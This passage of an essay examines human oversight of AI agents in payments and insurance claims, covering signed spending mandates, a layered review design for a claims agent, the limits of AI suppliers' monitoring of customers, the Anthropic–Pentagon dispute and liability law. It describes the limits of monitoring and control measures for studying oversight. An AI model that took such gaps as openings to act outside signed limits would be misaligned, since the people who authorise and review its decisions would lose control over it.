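A person can also approve an agent's acts before anyone knows exactly what they will be. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, does this in its "Human Not Present" mode. Suppose the insurer has finally paid the homeowner, and she asks her own agent to buy oak flooring for up to €900 from any of three shops by Friday. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, the purchase would work like this:

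1. The agent turns her request into precise limits on what it may buy and pay.
2. A trusted screen shows her the limits, and she signs them. The screen must run on fixed code and not on a language model. The signed limits name the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent chooses the flooring, the shop signs the exact order, and the agent signs its approval with its own key.
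4. The shop checks the order against her limits, and the company that holds her payment details checks the payment. Both must use fixed code.
5. The agent receives signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute. It may not try a second order under the limits unless it has received a rejection of the first.

The homeowner makes one decision while she is paying attention, instead of answering a prompt for each shop. If the agent tries to spend €950, the check will stop it, however persuasive its reasons are. But fixed code can only enforce limits that someone has written down. The agent could still buy ugly flooring for €890, or flooring that doesn't suit a damp kitchen. The agent also drafts the limits, and she might sign them without reading them.

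The harder problem in Europe is the law on payments. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, explains that a customer's consent can cover a series of payments, but that authenticating the customer is a separate requirement. Strong customer authentication usually combines two kinds of proof, such as a PIN and a phone. For online purchases, it must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. Britain has the same rule, and the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* requires the payer to be aware of the amount and the payee. The homeowner doesn't know the final price or the shop when she signs her limits.

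An agent's developer probably cannot rely on the exemption for payments that a shop initiates, such as a monthly subscription. The text that EU negotiators agreed this spring limits the exemption to payments "without any interaction or involvement of the payer" (Council of the European Union, *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations*, 2026). *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that a customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment herself. She has also given her authority to the agent, while the exemption requires her to give it to the shop. *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence* (Grabowski and Costea, 2026) likewise concludes that agents' payments are not equivalent to payments that a shop initiates.

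None of the ways around this is ideal. The homeowner could give each shop a standing mandate and authenticate herself when she sets it up, which is a lot of trouble for one floor. She could confirm the final price on her phone, which brings back human approval but takes only a few seconds. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests giving the agent a token limited in time and scope as evidence that she authenticated herself earlier. The law firm adds that no current rule explicitly covers authentication by something other than a human, so companies may need to ask regulators first.

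The new EU text would let the European Banking Authority propose exemptions based on fraud risk or amount, so small purchases by agents could become easier. It is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that will cover delegated authority for agents (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

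Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) predicts that disputes will increasingly depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it. Google's protocol would supply good evidence of what the homeowner signed. But a court could accept that evidence and still find that nobody had authenticated the payment as the law requires.

Businesses can also set limits in advance. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits and records the attempt.

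An insurer could use the same method for payments by having its head of claims authorise the agent to pay water damage claims of up to $5,000, with a daily ceiling. The method would work much less well for refusals. The homeowner who signs a limit for her flooring risks her own money, but a head of claims who signs permission for 200 refusals risks other people's. Nobody would have considered any of those claims, so the signature would not be the individual review that Anthropic's policy requires.

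### When reviewers stop handling claims

All of these designs need adjusters who can recognise a bad refusal. Adjusters learned to do that by handling claims, which is now the agent's job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken oversight because people hand over more of the work and lose the practice that taught them to judge it. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

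The argument is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure any loss of skill. An adjuster who used to spend most of the day on easy cases might even get better at difficult ones by carefully reviewing 25 refusals a day. The danger is greater for an adjuster who sees only files the agent has already organised, because they get little practice in deciding which record to request, the skill needed for the kitchen claim.

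New staff have a bigger problem, since they may never have handled a claim. IMDA warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks people train on, which may leave employees unable to do critical work if the agent breaks down. It advises employers to identify each job's core skills and give staff enough training and real work to preserve them.

The World Economic Forum article compares this with pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. Adjusters could likewise handle some claims from start to finish without the agent. The insurer could test both adjuster and agent by running the agent on the same claims in the background and comparing the results, since disagreements would show where one of them had gone wrong. This practice would take working time, and a manager under pressure would probably cut it first.

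### An arrangement for the claims agent

An insurer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Adjusters write a plan for each type of claim. The software stops the agent from proposing a refusal until it has opened every photograph and requested every record on the list. An automated reviewer then compares the agent's note with the photographs.
2. The agent pays valid claims in full by itself, within limits that the head of claims has signed.
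3. An adjuster reviews every refusal and reduced payment before it takes effect. The adjuster sees the photographs and the homeowner's account first, records a view, and then sees the agent's note and recommendation.
4. The homeowner receives the proposed refusal with the facts behind it and has ten days to reply to a named adjuster. If she doesn't reply, the adjuster's decision stands.
5. An adjuster also approves any letter that could end a claim, and the agent can't close a claim as withdrawn by itself.
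6. The insurer plants five errors a day. Each month, auditors recheck 299 paid claims for hidden underpayments, and each quarter they recheck 299 refusals.
7. Adjusters review files for no more than five hours a day and spend one day a week handling claims without the agent.

Reviewing the 200 refusals and reduced payments takes 40 hours a day. If 50 letters and withdrawals also need 12 minutes each, they add ten hours, and the audits and planted errors add about five. If each adjuster reviews for five hours a day, four days out of five, the insurer needs 14 people. That is nearly three times the original five, but reviewing all 2,000 decisions under the same conditions would take 100 people.

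Under this arrangement, the insurer would probably have paid for the homeowner's floor. The agent would have had to request the water company's log, an adjuster would have seen the split pipe before reading "gradual leak", and the homeowner could have corrected the note herself. An insurer that used OpenAI's models might also have to review large payments.

Mistakes would remain. If 20 of the 200 adverse decisions were wrong and the adjusters caught 80% of them, four wrong decisions would go out each day, or about 1,000 over 250 working days, unless the customers replied in time. An audit of 299 refusals would probably find six or seven such errors, so the insurer could not honestly claim an error rate below 1%. Nobody would review the case of a caller whom a telephone assistant had persuaded not to claim. A blurred photograph could also mislead the agent, the automated reviewer and the adjuster.

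The arrangement would be most at risk after a storm. If claims tripled for two weeks, the agent could process them as they arrived, but the refusals, reduced payments and letters would need 150 hours of review a day instead of 50. The insurer could keep each review at 12 minutes and let proposed refusals wait while the agent kept paying valid claims. Or it could meet its usual deadlines by cutting each review to four minutes.

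## Who answers for a wrong decision, and who enforces the rule?

If the insurer cut its reviews to four minutes after a storm, the company that supplied its AI model would probably never find out. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models, and it can warn customers, slow them down or cut them off. But it can monitor only the model's inputs and outputs, so a proposed refusal looks the same whether an adjuster then studies the photographs for 12 minutes or the insurer's software sends the letter at once.

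Agents reveal a little more than the old scoring program did, because they act through tool calls. If an agent judges coverage and sends the refusal letter two seconds later, probably nobody reviewed the decision. But if the agent sends its letters to an adjuster's queue, Anthropic can't see what happens there and would have to ask. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which apply to American schools, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use.

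The published figures don't show whether Anthropic has ever acted against a user for leaving out human review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. It doesn't break them down by reason, and the total includes bans for breaching other terms, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. Users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed.

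There seems to be no public case of an AI company penalising a customer for failing to have a person review a decision. It may have happened privately, since neither side would gain much by announcing it. But a claims manager deciding how much to spend on review has no public example to worry about. An AI company might hesitate to cut off an insurer, because doing so would also stop the insurer's agent from paying valid claims.

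### Who pays under the contract

The review clause may matter more after something goes wrong. Anthropic's school terms leave the customer to judge where human review is appropriate. They also require the customer to defend Anthropic against third-party claims arising from breaches of the usage policy, and to pay any resulting judgment.

If a school uses Claude to grade an essay that determines admission and nobody reviews the grades, the school breaks Anthropic's usage policy. If a rejected pupil's parents then sue both the school and Anthropic, the school may have to pay Anthropic's costs as well as its own, except to the extent that Anthropic's own misconduct or breach caused the problem. If the school claims its own losses from Anthropic, the terms generally limit what it can recover to $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. That limit does not apply to the school's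 duty to cover Anthropic's costs.

An insurer's contract may differ, and a large insurer could negotiate. But under terms like these, Anthropic can benefit from the clause without inspecting anyone's review process. If someone sues, it only needs to show that the customer skipped the review.

### The Pentagon's refusal

In the best-documented dispute over a usage policy, the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It had been using Claude under those terms. The ban on autonomous warfare resembles a human review rule, because a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the necessary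 guardrails did not exist.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

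The government's basic objection was that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

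The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, and two courts reached opposite results. In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge read the law more narrowly, saying its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

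On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

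Meanwhile, the Pentagon found other suppliers. Michael said in September that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The California judge ruled for Anthropic on most points but said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so even a complete win in court would not force the Pentagon to accept the two limits.

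The California court also found that Anthropic could not enforce those limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The version for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't access the scores. The Pentagon could presumably have signed the contract and ignored the limits. Instead it fought hard against them, which suggests that even an unverifiable clause can matter to a customer, perhaps because the customer's own lawyers would insist on compliance.

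In a memo justifying the designation, the Pentagon also counted it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. An AI company that wants to keep a large customer may therefore avoid asking how long the customer's reviewers spend on each file.

The government has also considered overriding such clauses generally. In March 2026 the agency that manages much of the federal government's purchasing proposed requiring AI suppliers to allow their systems to be used for any "lawful Government purpose", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Crowell's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the draft clause would take precedence over the seller's commercial terms. Under such a clause, an American benefits agency could let a model refuse applications without review wherever the law allowed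 it, regardless of the AI company's usage policy.

An insurer can't blacklist its supplier, but it can buy from a competitor with weaker terms. Switching suppliers doesn't exempt it from a law that applies to every insurer in the market.

### The nearest person

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from a 2019 essay by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. It describes a person who is better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can end up protecting the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from a crash.

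One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but operators thought it was shut because of a control panel light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. The adjuster has a similar problem with the flooded kitchen, because "gradual leak" on the screen shows only what the agent wrote, not what happened to the pipe.

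A later case shows that one party can be punished for a fatal error while another compensates the victim's family. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her family within weeks. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

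The adjuster would probably be in much the same position. Employers usually have to pay for mistakes their staff make at work, so the homeowner would claim against the insurer. But the adjuster could still lose their job over a file they had ninety seconds to read. Doctors who review claims can also put their licences at risk. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state's medical board could investigate an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve gallbladder surgery.

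### When the software supplier is responsible

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and none hired him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests no recruiter read the application.

Workday replied that it was not the employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims proceed. American discrimination law also covers an employer's "agents", in the legal sense of people or firms to whom it delegates work. Lin held that Workday could be one, because Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet or an email program,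 which an employer might use when rejecting people but which takes no part in the decision. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

Those rulings show that a supplier can't necessarily escape a lawsuit by saying the customer made the final decision, though they did not decide whether the software discriminated. A company that sells a claims agent looks much like Workday, because its product reads the evidence and recommends a result. A company that only supplies the underlying model could argue it is closer to the maker of the spreadsheet.

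The reasoning applies only to discrimination, though. An agent that misreads photographs equally often for everyone could wrongly refuse thousands of claims without breaking the laws Mobley relied on.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer fails to comply.

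Under the directive, a third party's mistake that contributed to the damage also does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim, and a contract cannot exclude that liability. A developer therefore couldn't refuse to compensate a patient because a reviewer clicked approve, or because a usage policy required a better review. It could still try to recover some of the money from the reviewer's employer afterwards.

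However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. The agent's refusal deprived the homeowner of an insurance payment, which is none of these, and the damage to her floor came from the burst pipe. The Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

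### A wrongly refused operation

Suppose a private health insurer in Munich uses an AI claims agent bought from a software company, which built it on another company's model. When a man needs a back operation, the agent wrongly records that he has not tried physiotherapy and recommends refusal. A doctor employed by the insurer approves the refusal after eight seconds. By the time the man wins his appeal, the delay has caused permanent nerve damage.

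| Who might pay | Reason | Effect of the doctor's click |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | It owed him cover and is responsible for its staff | No excuse, since the doctor acted for the insurer |
| Reviewing doctor | Personal negligence, or discipline by a professional body | Creates the risk |
| Claims software company | It sold a defective product that injured him | Does not reduce what it owes him |
| AI company | The model was a defective component | Does not reduce what it owes him |

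The man would probably sue the insurer first, because he has a contract with it. Suing the two technology companies successfully would be harder, because he would have to show that an agent that sometimes misreads medical letters is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the misreading injured him. The software company might answer that it sold a tool for assessing claims, not for treating patients. The AI company might add that its model worked normally and that the software company had given it bad instructions. Courts have not yet decided such cases under the new rules.

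An American patient could get much less. If the woman in Sacramento whose health plan refused her knee operation has that plan through a private employer, federal law usually limits her to the benefit she was owed. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that patients could not avoid this limit by suing under state law. She might get the operation, but no compensation for months of pain or permanent damage. If she had bought the plan herself, she could sue the plan for bad faith under California law and claim much more. The difference depends on who arranged her insurance and has little to do with whether a doctor signed off on the refusal.

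### Does the reviewer protect the patient or the company?

Defenders of mandatory review can point out that it gives the patient's lawyer someone to question. The doctor in Munich would have to explain the eight seconds, and the insurer would have to explain why it allowed them. Without a reviewer, the insurer might say only that its system performed within normal limits. A legal duty to review also makes some cases easier to prove, because the patient can show that the insurer broke a specific rule and doesn't have to establish what a careful insurer would have done.

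Critics can answer that the law often rewards a company for adding a person, however little that person does. Decisions with real human involvement fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and a business can avoid California's rules on automated decisions by using a qualifying reviewer. In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. American courts also commonly hold that a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, and makers of medical AI could try a similar defence.

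These rules are reasonable if the doctor forms an independent judgment. But a company gets much of the benefit as soon as it hires the reviewer, and if the review was a formality, someone else has to discover that.

Drivers who said that Uber's software had dismissed them for fraud sued the company in the Netherlands under the GDPR. Uber replied that its staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, in several of the cases, Uber had not shown that this involvement was much more than symbolic. The court therefore treated those dismissals as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

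The drivers could enforce the law themselves, and Uber had to produce the evidence of review. The owner of the flooded kitchen has neither advantage under an AI company's usage policy. She is not a party to the company's contract and may never learn that it exists.

A reviewer therefore adds to accountability if the company remains fully responsible for the decision and must prove that the review was real. If the company can escape responsibility by naming a reviewer, requiring one may leave the homeowner worse off than simply holding the insurer liable.

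### Proof of review

Regulators could require insurers to keep several kinds of evidence:

- **Logs of what the reviewer opened.** The record should show whether the adjuster looked at the photographs before or after the agent's recommendation, and what the adjuster changed. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short for someone who discovers the mistake a year later, and a system's log may not record what the reviewer did.
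- **Time spent on each file.** An average can conceal a lot. If half of the refusals take 23 minutes and the other half take one minute, the average is 12 minutes.
- **Tested catch rates.** An outside auditor should choose the planted errors and mix them into the normal workload, so that the insurer can't pick easy ones or give its adjusters extra time on the day.
- **Targets and pay.** A regulator could ask for the kind of staff evaluation and pay records that UnitedHealth has to hand over in the Minnesota case, without waiting for a lawsuit. A bonus for closing files quickly might explain a low catch rate better than the training records.

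Tested catch rates are the best of these kinds of evidence, because the others show only that a proper review was possible. Catch rates are also the hardest to fake, whereas an adjuster can appear to review photographs by opening them all without looking at any.

Collecting this evidence could also harm the reviewers, because an insurer could use a log of every click to see how hard each adjuster works and push the slowest ones to hurry. Regulators could reduce that risk by asking for results by team and forbidding employers to discipline individuals over review times. They would still need access to single files when a customer complained.

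AI companies could ask for the same evidence. An insurer might send its AI supplier a yearly summary of its catch rates, checked by the outside auditor. The supplier would learn far more from this than from monitoring the model. But if only one supplier demanded the summary, it might lose customers to those that didn't, so regulators are better placed to start requiring this evidence.

European regulators already have a basis for asking an insurer to prove its claim that a person made the decision, because the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. Regulators should ask for figures from the busiest two weeks of the year as well as the annual average, since adjusters are most likely to rush in those weeks.
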